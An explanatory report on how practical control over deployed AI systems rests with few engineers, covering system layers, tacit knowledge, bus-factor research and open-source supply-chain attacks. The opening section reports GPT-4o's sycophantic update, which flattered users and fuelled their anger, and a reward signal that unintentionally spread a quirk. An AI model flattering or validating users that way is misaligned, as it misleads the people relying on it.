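# Concentration of practical control over AI systems in small technical staffs

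## What it takes to change how a deployed AI system behaves

A deployed AI system is one that people use for real work, such as a chatbot on an insurer's website, a coding assistant, or a tool that sorts applications in a government office. Formal authority over the system is the recognised right to decide how it should behave. This right usually belongs to the board and the executives who answer to it in a company, and to a minister or the head of an agency in government. Practical control is the ability to change or stop what the system does, with or without that right. Often only a few engineers have this ability, which affects how secure the system is, whether it can keep running after an engineer resigns, and who governs it from day to day.

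Suppose the head of a hospital orders the hospital's AI assistant to stop giving advice on drug doses. Someone then has to find the setting that produces the advice, log in with an account that can change it, and make the change. The same person has to check that the assistant no longer gives advice on doses but still reads out a prescription when a nurse asks for one. The head of the hospital probably can't do any of these steps alone.

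Practical control therefore requires both permission and know-how. Permission consists of accounts, keys (secret codes that let a person or program into a system) and the right to approve or reject changes that others propose. Know-how is an understanding of what to change and what effect the change will have. A person can have one without the other. A chief technology officer may have an administrator's account but not know what half the settings do, while an engineer who left last month may understand all of them but have no login. An administrator can revoke permission in minutes, and most systems list who has it. Nobody keeps such a list for know-how, so an organisation can depend on two people for years without noticing.

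### From a question to an answer

When a customer asks a health insurer's assistant whether her plan covers physiotherapy after a knee operation, the software sends her question to a particular version of a language model. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned during training. The software also sends a system prompt before the question, containing the operator's standing instructions to the model, which might require short answers and forbid any promise of payment. A search program adds passages from the insurer's policy documents, and the model may call a tool, such as a program that looks up the customer's plan. Filters check both the question and the draft answer. The system logs the exchange but shows the customer only the final answer, so she cannot tell which part of the system shaped it.

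A model's configuration is the settings around it, including the choice of model version. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a study of the AI systems that developers use internally, adopts a definition of an AI system that includes retrieval databases and certain prompts as well as the weights, because these strongly influence what the system can do. An engineer with no access to the weights can therefore still change the system a great deal.

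At a company that runs a large assistant, the layers usually divide up roughly like this:

| Layer | What staff can change | How soon it reaches users | Trace | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and weights | Which trained model answers; through retraining, its habits | A day or two to switch versions in a very large service; weeks or months to retrain | Release record, training code and data | Research staff for training, infrastructure engineers for the switch |
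| System prompt and default settings | Tone, length, refusals, how long the model reasons | Within hours | An entry in a change history, if staff keep the prompt in one | Product engineers and specialists in model behaviour |
| Retrieved documents | Which texts the search can reach and which it ranks first | As soon as the search index updates | Edit history of the document store; the AI settings look the same as before | Data engineers, and the departments that write the documents |
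| Tools and permissions | What the system can look up, send, buy or delete | Almost at once | Access records, here and in the connected program | Platform and security engineers |
| Filters | Which questions and answers the service blocks | Minutes to hours | Change history; a user sees at most a refusal | Safety staff |
| Logs | What the system records, for how long, and who can read it | Users notice nothing | A gap, which only a separate record would explain | Infrastructure and security engineers |

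The timings for models and prompts fit incidents that two developers have described publicly. The other timings reflect common engineering practice. In a small deployment, one person may do several of these jobs. Some of the people who hold these controls do not think of themselves as AI staff. For example, a clerk who rewrites the insurer's page on physiotherapy changes what the assistant tells customers. Anyone who can alter the logs may be able to hide a change to any other layer.

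OpenAI's trouble with its GPT-4o model in April 2025 shows that some layers of a deployed system can be changed faster than others. The company rolled out a new version in ChatGPT over a Thursday and Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they started to restore the previous model, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the edit to the system prompt could affect a very large number of people within hours.

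A year later Anthropic had a different problem, in which the company had made all the changes itself and still struggled to connect them with their effects. Users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, complained in March and April 2026 that the product had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

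- On 4 March engineers lowered the default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. They reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March they released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the assistant lost track of why it was doing things. They fixed the bug on 10 April.
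- On 16 April they added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers shorter, and removed it on 20 April.

Each change affected a different share of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague general decline. The company's own tests did not at first reproduce the complaints, and the bug in the second change had already passed several human and automated code reviews. After engineers began tracking that bug, they took more than a week to confirm the cause. A change history can show who altered a setting and when, but it does not establish that the setting caused a particular complaint, and for some weeks nobody at Anthropic knew which changes were responsible.

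Both accounts come from the companies themselves, after public embarrassment, and neither company disclosed how many employees could have made the changes. The accounts are good evidence on speed and on the difficulty of diagnosis, but they are no evidence either way on whether only a few people control the systems.

### Knowledge that its holders cannot write down

An organisation could print its list of permissions on a few sheets of paper, but it could not do the same with the know-how, partly because skills in general are hard to put into words. The Hungarian-British philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with skills such as cycling. He could ride a bicycle, but he could not tell anyone how he kept his balance. He argued that a skilled person relies on many particulars while attending to something else, and that focusing on any one of them alone destroys its meaning.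 The better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his book *The Tacit Dimension*.

Tacit knowledge among technical staff is know-how that they use but have not written down and may be unable to state fully. An engineer who has been too busy to document a setting can do it later, but one who recognises a bad answer on sight and cannot explain how is unable to write that skill down.

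The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, rather than the program text and documents, as most people assumed. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which someone who has a theory of an activity can do it, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, describes Naur's theory as an understanding of how a system behaves, why it is built the way it is, and how people can change it without breaking it.

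Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B had the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and a contract for personal advice from group A. It sent its proposed extensions to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had ignored facilities that were already in the compiler and described at length in the documents, and had proposed patches that would have wrecked the design. Group A's members spotted this instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the new compiler without such guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had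 made that structure useless.

His second case was an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it for years, and could not think of any further document that would help them. The teams who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group easily solved.

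Naur argued that more documentation would not close the gap. To modify a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and people can no more reduce that kind of resemblance to rules than they can the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. He therefore described a program as alive while a team with the theory is in charge and "retains control over all modifications". The program dies when the team dissolves, though it may go on running and producing useful results. Its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive by working closely with those who already have the theory, but Naur considered reviving a dead one from its documents alone "strictly impossible".

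That last claim goes further than his evidence, which consists of two cases from his own experience or that of people he knew. Group B did get its compiler, and later programmers kept changing it for a decade without group A. They lost the ability to change it well, which is a weaker result than death. Even so, an organisation may have the code, the documents and every password, and still be able to make only clumsy changes whose consequences it does not foresee.

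### Why the effect of a prompt is hard to predict

A system prompt is written in ordinary prose, so it is easier to read than a program, but its effect is much harder to predict. In Naur's day, a patient reader could at least work out what a given line of a program would do. The effect of a system prompt depends on how a particular model responds to it, which engineers find out by trying it.

For example, on 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt that limited the text between the assistant's actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. The instruction did not mention code quality. Staff tested it for several weeks and found no harm in the evaluations they chose. When engineers later investigated, they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance for both of the models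 they examined. Anthropic attributed the damage to the instruction in combination with other prompt changes, so understanding the instruction alone would not have been enough to predict it.

Training is even more opaque. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an inquiry into why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the frequency of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175%. Months later, staff noticed that users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". During training, OpenAI had encouraged that personality's playful style with a reward signal, an automatic score that makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signal unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited. The habit then spread to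 answers given without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own outputs as training material. By the time staff found the cause, the next model was already in training, and they had to use a written instruction to suppress mentions of creatures in OpenAI's coding tool.

The goblins were harmless, and the episode also gives a reason not to call such knowledge tacit. Once staff had investigated, they could write the explanation down, and OpenAI published it. The results of Anthropic's line-by-line tests can be written down too. Much of what looks like intuition about AI systems may only be what nobody has measured yet. But written results soon go out of date, because each model behaves a little differently and Anthropic's engineers retune the product around every new one. Even a careful record of what a prompt did to the last model is at best a hint about what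 it will do to the next.

Some of the knowledge does seem to be tacit in Polanyi's full sense. Before a launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI spend time talking to the new model, which they call "vibe checks". Before the sycophantic update, some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and several worried more about tone and style. The formal tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI launched the update and later judged that it should have listened to the testers. One correct hunch is weak evidence, because the company did not disclose how often such hunches are wrong. The episode does show that know-how and the power to decide can belong to different people, since the testers who sensed a fault could not block the release.

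### Where the know-how resides

If part of the know-how exists only in people, an organisation needs some idea of where the rest of it is. The fullest recent account is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from RAND, an American policy research institute, of how developers could protect it from theft. The study draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 specialists in AI and security. It covers the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, including prompting methods, retrieval and the use of tools, which an operator also adjusts in a deployed system.

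They find this know-how in code, documents, conversations and people's minds, and one item is often in several of these at once. A recipe for training a model exists as program files, internal write-ups and the knowledge of those who devised it, and copies accumulate in chat logs, shared notebooks, abandoned branches of code and drafts of conference talks. Items range from a trick for wording a prompt, which fits into a few sentences of casual conversation, to a complete training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines. Some are shared among engineers and operations staff, while others are known only to a few researchers or recorded only in confidential design papers. People who leave may not recognise that some of their knowledge is proprietary, so an exit interview that asks departing engineers to list what they know will miss some of it.

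Know-how can leak to a competitor even when the organization it came from can no longer use it, because its usefulness depends on the recipient's background and resources. This explains much of the apparent conflict between the RAND researchers and Naur. The RAND researchers worry that valuable know-how escapes too easily, in a chat at a party or a glimpse of a whiteboard, while Naur held that even a well-documented design would not pass from one competent team to another. A sentence about a training trick is very useful to a rival engineer who already has the background to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen recipe has value only for someone with the computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A hospital that has just lost its only AI engineer is not in that position and may get very little from the notes left behind.

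### Loss, misuse and direction from above

Concentrated control can cause problems even when nobody means harm. If an engineer resigns or falls ill, the organisation may find that its system still answers customers but has died in Naur's sense, because nobody left understands it well enough to change it. Software researchers measure this risk with the bus factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project.

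An engineer who stays in the job may use their access for purposes the employer never approved. Security specialists treat this as part of insider risk, the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or by mistake. Documentation and training reduce dependence on one person, but they do little against this risk and may increase the number of people who know enough to do damage.

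In other cases, the few engineers with practical control follow instructions from someone with formal authority to make a change that colleagues, customers or the public would reject if they knew of it. A check for proper approval will not stop such a change, because it has proper approval. Stix and colleagues raise a version of this worry about AI companies, where some individuals have privileged access to advanced systems that outsiders never see, and where power might build up undetected. Their scenario is hypothetical and concerns future systems, but the mechanism requires only a leader, a system that many people rely on, and a technical staff small enough to instruct in one meeting.

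Reducing one of these dangers can increase the others. A company that cuts the number of people who can edit its system prompt from twenty to two has fewer potential saboteurs, but it is in more trouble when one of the two resigns, and an executive who wants a quiet change has only two people to persuade.

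## How many people a software project can lose: the bus factor

The bus factor is the smallest number of departures that would stall a project. The name comes from a grim joke about how many people a bus would have to hit, and some researchers write "truck factor" instead. People worried about this before either name existed. In 1994 an employee of NIST, the American standards institute, posted an invented news item about the death of Guido van Rossum, creator of the programming language Python, to the Python mailing list. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on van Rossum.

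Members of a six-person team usually know whose departure would hurt the project, but in a large project there may be no one who knows this. Researchers therefore estimate a large project's bus factor from its version history, the record that a program such as Git keeps of who changed which file and when.

### From a version history to a number

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, published the method that most later researchers have built on. Their program lists a project's source files, leaving out documentation, images and code copied from elsewhere, and merges the accounts of anyone who has worked under several names. It then goes through the history of each file and gives every developer who has changed it a score, the degree of authorship (DOA):

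DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer being scored created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes that developer has made to the file, and AC is the number all other developers have made. The natural logarithm, ln, grows slowly, so the hundredth change by another developer lowers the score much less than the first. Other researchers derived the coefficients in earlier experiments on different software. The score is an estimate of who could maintain the file.

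A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the highest score for that file. Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it ten times, while Ben has changed it four times. Ana's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.640 − 0.517, or about 5.51. Ben's is 3.293 + 0.656 − 0.770, or about 3.18. Ben does not count as an author because his score is below 3.293 and is only 58% of Ana's. If Ana made no more changes, Ben would become a co-author with his ninth change, when his score would be 4.00 and hers 5.29.

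In the last step, the program removes people one at a time, each time choosing whoever is an author of the most files, until fewer than half the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the bus factor.

An AI team could apply the same count to its configuration files. Suppose it has ten, and Ana is the sole author of six, Ben of two and Chen of two. Without Ana, only four files have an author, so the bus factor is 1. If Ben works on two of Ana's files until he is a co-author of both, six files still have an author without Ana. The program then removes Ben, who is now an author of four files, and only Chen's two are left, so the bus factor is 2.

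One shared file would have been enough, because five files out of ten is not fewer than half. Nine edits by Ben to a single file can therefore double the team's bus factor, even if he has learned nothing about the five files that only Ana understands. The program also removes the most prolific author each time instead of trying every combination, so it can miss a smaller group whose loss would do the same damage.

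### Do developers agree with the number?

Avelino and colleagues ran their program on 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share and edit code. The bus factor was 1 in 34% of them and 2 in another 31%. The core of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had the highest bus factor, 57.

The researchers then asked the developers about these results in public posts on the projects' own pages, and got usable answers from 62 projects. Among the clear answers, 84% agreed at least partly that the program had named the main developers, but only 53% agreed at least partly that the project would be in trouble without them. Most of those who disagreed said that somebody else could take over, and one of them said that the main author of his project had already left and the project was fine. So the program seems good at identifying the key people but much less good at predicting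 what happens when they leave.

A project's bus factor can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, includes thousands of short recipes, each for installing one program, and contributors keep adding more. Its bus factor was 250 with the recipes and 2 without them. The larger number is how many people could leave before half the recipes had nobody to maintain them, but the project would still be in trouble if the two people who understand the rest resigned.

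Different methods can also disagree about the same project. In *Guiding Effort Allocation in Open-Source Software Projects Using Bus Factor Analysis*, Lisan and Norris (2024) tried several methods on scientific computing software and asked the principal developers for their own estimates. They did not try the 2016 method.

| Project | Bus factor, by method | Key developers, in the principal developers' view | How many of them the project could lose |
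|---|---|---|---|
| Hypre | 5, 10, 12, 29 | 17 | 3 |
| NWChem | 7, 13, 13 | 4 | 2 |
| PETSc | 28, 32 | 7 | 4 |

The figure of 29 for Hypre, which has 34 contributors, is not very reliable. The method removes random groups of people, and to save time Lisan and Norris tried only 10 groups of each size, while the method's inventors had tried 1,000. With so few samples, it is easy to miss a small but vital group. Still, every method gave a higher number than the developers thought they could lose, so the calculations overstated how safe these three projects were.

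In *Bus Factor In Practice*, Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues (2022) tried to improve the 2016 method by including work other than changes to code. The 269 engineers they surveyed ranked code changes as the most important way to build and share knowledge of a project, followed by reviews of other people's changes. The new formula gave credit for reviews and meetings, and halved the weight of each contribution about every five months. The researchers tested it on 13 projects at JetBrains, a company that makes tools for programmers, against the estimates of 14 engineers who worked on them. The new formula was wrong by 5.46 people on average and the 2016 method by 5.80. The improvement is small, and an error of five people is large for a quantity that is often one or two, although the engineers' own estimates for the big projects also varied widely.

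The survey also casts doubt on the halfway mark at which the 2016 program stops. Most respondents thought a project would be in trouble before a fifth of its files had lost everyone who knew them. By that standard, Ana's team would have a problem if Chen alone left.

A bus factor for each folder is probably more useful than one number for a whole project. *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that colours each folder by its bus factor, calculated from only the last 18 months of changes. A manager can untick a name and see which folders would be left without an expert. The researchers tested the tool's speed on 935 projects but did not test whether its warnings were right.

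### After the key people leave

A low bus factor matters only if key people leave and nobody replaces them. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, followed 1,932 of the most popular projects on GitHub, 57% of which had a bus factor of 1. They recalculated the bus factor for every year of each project's life and counted developers as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's latest one. By this test, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their key developers at some point. Of these, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning that at least one new person learned enough of the code to count as a key developer. In 86% of the recoveries it was exactly one person, so the project was often about as fragile as before.

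These recoveries suggest that Naur went too far in calling it "strictly impossible" to revive a program from its documents alone. In 41% of them, all the new key developers made their first contribution after the old ones had left. The newcomers could still have learned from minor contributors or written to the former maintainers, and the projects were small, with a median of 54 files. The developers who answered the 2016 survey seem to have more faith in documents than Naur had. When asked what would soften the loss of a main author, they named documentation more than twice as often as anything else.

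Thirty-three of the new maintainers answered questions for the 2019 study. More than half had taken over because they used the software themselves. The obstacle they mentioned most was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting access to the main copy of the code. They had the skills to maintain it, or were learning them, but the people who could have given them access had left.

In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on 36,464 projects, most of them much less popular. The paper's full title presents it as a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue. Almost 90% of the projects had lost all their key developers at least once, usually within three years of starting, and 27% of those had recovered by finding others to take over. Such losses are therefore much more common than the joke about the bus suggests, but they can still do harm. The researchers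 did not measure what happened to the people who relied on the software, but if anything, the low recovery rate is evidence against the title's claim.

The gap between 16% and 90% comes at least partly from the choice of projects. The 2019 study covered the most popular projects and excluded any openly marked as unmaintained, while the 2024 study included any project with at least 20 stars (the site's equivalent of a "like"), ten contributors and two years of history. Many of the extra projects were probably side projects that their developers lost interest in. For software that many people depend on, the lower figure is probably the better guide. The findings also conflict on which projects recover. Those that recovered were younger and had fewer contributors than the rest in the 2019 study, but were older and had more in the 2024 study, so neither age nor size reliably predicts recovery.

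Some of the departures in these counts were temporary. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021) examined the working rhythms of 538 core developers. According to Nourry and colleagues' summary of the results, every core developer took at least one break, 45% disengaged completely for a year or more, and those who stopped had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. Jabrayilzade and colleagues point out that some projects end because nobody needs them any longer. A version history does not show whether users still need a project that has ended.

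The best evidence that a community can absorb a sudden loss comes from Rust, a programming language that the software organisation Mozilla had sponsored. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems (2025)* compared activity around Rust after Mozilla laid off staff with the earlier trend. Developers made fewer changes and started fewer new projects than the trend predicted, but they did not leave in greater numbers or abandon more existing projects. Counting only abandoned projects would therefore miss the damage, which was in work that never began.

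The effects are easier to see inside companies. Of the 12 professionals whom Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed, eight had had to revive a project that nobody left on the team understood. One revival took up to six person-months, and in two cases the team rewrote parts of the system from scratch. One interviewee found that the engineer who had left usually gave answers too general to be useful. All eight described projects their employers had thought worth saving, so we can learn little from the interviews about how often companies abandon such projects. In the survey, 63% of engineers said that in the past year they had worked on at least one project at high risk of being left with nobody who understood it.

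### The open-source layer beneath AI systems

Companies that deploy AI systems often run them on open-source software that their own engineers did not write. This software includes inference engines, which load a model's weights and produce its answers, and libraries that connect a product to the model. If the few people who maintain such a library stop working on it or lose control of it, every product built on it has a problem.

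Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp, one of the best-known inference engines, in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary computers. Other popular tools, such as Ollama and LM Studio, rely on it. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) classified 7,681 accepted contributions to llama.cpp by contributor. The share made by individuals fell from about 65% in the earliest quarters to about 30% by 2026, as the share made by companies and the core team grew. Companies that release models did very little of the work needed to run them. The median company contributed nothing to the code that supports its own model, and the core team and people with no known employer wrote most of that code. The leading individual contributor to the code for NVIDIA's chips, by far the most active hardware section, was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of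 Technology working in a personal capacity.

In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became full-time employees of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Until then they had worked through a small company with start-up backing but no clear business model. A salary makes each of them less likely to leave, but a single decision by their employer could now take all of them off the project. The bus factor does not reflect this risk, because it counts people without regard to who pays them. The code remains under an open licence, so others who understood it well enough could continue the work.

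Many smaller engines have had no recent development. *The Silent Hyperparameter (2026)*, a study of how the choice of engine affects research results, lists 200 engines and related services, 44 of which had gone six months without a change to their main code. All but one of the 44 were among the 121 that users run on their own machines. The paper attributes this to the work quickly outgrowing what individual developers can do. That may be right, but in a young field some of these engines will be experiments that better ones replaced, and an ordinary break in development can last well over six months.

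Models also start out with few contributors. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that release open language models. Collaboration was selective and concentrated in the early stages, then widened after release. Most outsiders therefore join once the model exists, and they may never learn how the original team trained it.

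These activity figures and interview accounts fit the general pattern in open source, though they are not bus factors. Widely used software can depend on very few people. For example, OpenSSL, an encryption library on two thirds of web servers, had a single maintainer until 2014, according to the 2019 study by Avelino and colleagues.

A small group of maintainers is also a convenient target. xz Utils is a set of compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux, and for years one unpaid volunteer maintained it. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan submitted useful improvements. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that the maintainer was slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released versions containing a hidden way into computers that ran them. That March, before most systems had installed those versions,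 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logins were slightly slow and found the hidden access. *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the affair as a social engineering attack over several years that exploited the community's trust and the maintainer's fatigue.

The standard advice to a project with one maintainer is to find a second. The maintainer of xz did so, but the second maintainer was an attacker. Adding this person would have raised the project's bus factor and made the project look safer, even though it had become dangerous.

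In 2026 attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a common way to call models from many providers. The first attack was in March. PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software, said in its *Incident Report* (2026) that the attackers exploited another tool to obtain a token, a type of key that programs use. Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI and stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them.

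When someone posted a public warning on GitHub about the attack on LiteLLM, the project owner's account closed it. FutureSearch, the firm that first reported the attack to PyPI, concluded in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that LiteLLM's author was "very likely fully compromised". Proulx (2026), in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, found that the attackers had used the hijacked account to close the warning, deface 15 of the organisation's code repositories and make 70 private ones public. One account had enough power to do all this, however many people understood LiteLLM's code. PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) by Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer.

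Within a week the company had a new release process with stronger checks (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026), but a second attack still came in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the attacker used a key that staff had published by mistake in May. Staff had noticed and removed the file but had not cancelled the key. It gave access to an internal tool for running AI agents, where the attacker found a token that gave control of all the project's code on GitHub. The security company Wiz estimated that the malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times.

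### What the count leaves out

The bus factor estimates who has know-how and doesn't account for permission. If six people understand a system prompt but only one has an account that can publish it, the bus factor may be several even though the team in practice depends on one person. In another team, twenty people might be able to publish a change while only one understands its effects. That team has a bus factor of 1 and is also exposed to mistakes by any of the twenty.

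The count would miss much of what shapes a deployed AI system. The 2016 program considers only source code, so it would probably skip a system prompt saved as a text file, and Ana's team would have to modify the program to include their configuration. If staff edit the prompt in a web page that keeps no history, there is nothing to count. Tacit knowledge also leaves no record to count, such as a researcher's memory of failed runs, which may be the valuable part of a training recipe.

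Even for ordinary code, the version history records who made a change, not who understood it. Jabrayilzade and colleagues note that a senior engineer who reviews everyone's work but seldom writes code may be missing from the list of key people. People who paste in code from an AI assistant may be on the list without understanding that code. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models (2025)* simulated a correction for this in 24 projects, and nearly every bus factor that changed went down.

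Publishing a project's bus factor can also have side effects. Jabrayilzade and colleagues consulted engineers, some of whom feared that an overestimate would give a team a false sense of security. One worried that engineers who saw their names on the list would feel irreplaceable and become harder to work with, and suggested showing the list only to managers.

Almost all the figures on bus factors and departures come from open-source projects, and none comes from a team that runs a commercial AI system. The 13 projects at JetBrains are the only closed company code among them, and the calculations for those projects were off by more than five people on average. Avelino and colleagues warned in 2016 against applying their results to closed software. Most open-source projects depend on one or two people, but it is an inference that an AI company's prompts or filters do too, and that inference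 could be wrong in either direction.

Unlike most volunteer projects, a company can pay people to stay, order them to train a colleague and hire a replacement. But the people who rescued abandoned open-source projects were often users who could read the code, which customers of a closed AI system cannot do. An engineer who leaves a company also normally loses access at once, and so cannot slowly return to the work as volunteers commonly do. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

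An organisation can easily learn more about its position by seeing how work goes when someone is on holiday. The engineers surveyed in 2022 ranked projects that stall whenever someone is ill or on holiday as their second most serious team problem. If Ana goes away for two weeks and Ben and Chen can make a routine change to her six files and tell whether it worked, the team is in better shape than its bus factor of 1 suggests.

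## What happens to human understanding when AI writes the code

Anyone who calculates a bus factor from a version history assumes that people understand the code they add. That was reasonable when they had to write it themselves. Now AI writes most of the new code at several leading AI companies, and an engineer can add a thousand lines to a product without reading them. If nobody else reads them either, the code may have no human expert, even if its version history lists many contributors.

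Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures. In May 2026 the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because the company cannot trace all of Claude's lines. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, so even staff who read as carefully as before had far more to read.

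Google says that AI writes 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AI was writing roughly 80% of his company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour.

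All three companies sell coding tools and they count in different ways, so these figures are rough. They also don't measure how well anybody understands the code. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### Why merging is weaker evidence than writing

Wheeler argues that AI has made the bus factor meaningless for the code it writes. In the past, somebody usually had to write code before it could enter a project, and writing anything complicated forced that person to form a theory of it in Naur's sense, at least for a while. The version history was therefore indirect evidence of who understood what, imperfect but right often enough to be useful.

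When an agent writes a file and an engineer merges it, the version history looks the same whether the engineer studied the code, skimmed it or never opened it. A program can still calculate a bus factor from that history, but in Wheeler's view the result shows only who merged the code, which may have nothing to do with who could repair it. Every measure that infers understanding from authorship has the same fault.

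Wheeler argues that the scores cannot be repaired by adjusting them, for example by subtracting lines that an agent wrote or giving less credit for a change that someone approved too quickly to have read. Any pattern in the history is now compatible with full, partial or no understanding, so the history no longer contains the information that an adjustment would need to recover.

This conclusion is too strong, because evidence can be compatible with every possibility and still make some of them more likely. Suppose that 90% of people who write a file by hand understand it, as do 50% of people who merge a generated file and 10% of colleagues who have never touched the file. Merging is then weaker evidence of understanding than writing, but someone who merged the file is still five times as likely to understand it as a colleague who never touched it. The history would become useless only if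 the 50% fell to 10%. If people who edited a generated file before merging it understood it more often than people who merged it within a minute, a formula that gave extra credit for edits would recover some of the lost evidence.

Wheeler presents no new data on any of these rates, but cites measurements by others as corroboration rather than proof. These include figures from the company Faros AI showing a sharp rise in the share of changes that teams merge without any review. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) reports a similar observation from two roundtables, where researchers and industry staff said that developers increasingly accept AI-generated code with limited scrutiny.

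Other evidence suggests that people do examine much of the code AI writes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from 718 firms that had adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Both findings can be true if teams approve some changes with little scrutiny and argue longer over the rest. Comments and revisions suggest that a reviewer engaged with the code, although some reviewers may be AI.

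At Anthropic, where human review has become a bottleneck, Claude now checks every proposed change before staff can merge it. The company estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The check improves reliability, but colleagues also used to learn about each other's work by reviewing it, and they lose that when Claude is the only reviewer.

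### Looking for errors in one's own code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people understand code they have just produced with AI. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program unaided, produced another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. This crossover design let the researchers compare each person's results across the three conditions. The programs removed a line break from the end of a text, converted percentages into grades, and calculated an invoice. None of the participants knew that a test of understanding would follow.

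The researchers then planted errors in the code, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition. Participants had to find four errors in each of their own two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, which they had never seen.

| | Self-written code | Code produced with AI chat | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
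| Seconds per error found, after statistical adjustment | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

On plain averages, participants therefore spent 20% less time on self-written code than on generated code and found 11% more of the errors. The researchers ran their significance test on the combined measure in the last row, which they adjusted for differences in skill, task and order. By that measure, people were about 22% quicker with self-written code, but this only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.043), and the true difference could plausibly be from 1% to 38%. The advantage of generated code over unseen code was much clearer (p < 0.001).

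Participants took about 25 minutes to write a program unaided and 15 minutes with the chat, so the extra half minute they then spent looking for errors in generated code was small next to the time saved. The test measured memory as well as understanding. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code. That advantage could shrink within weeks as people forget what they wrote.

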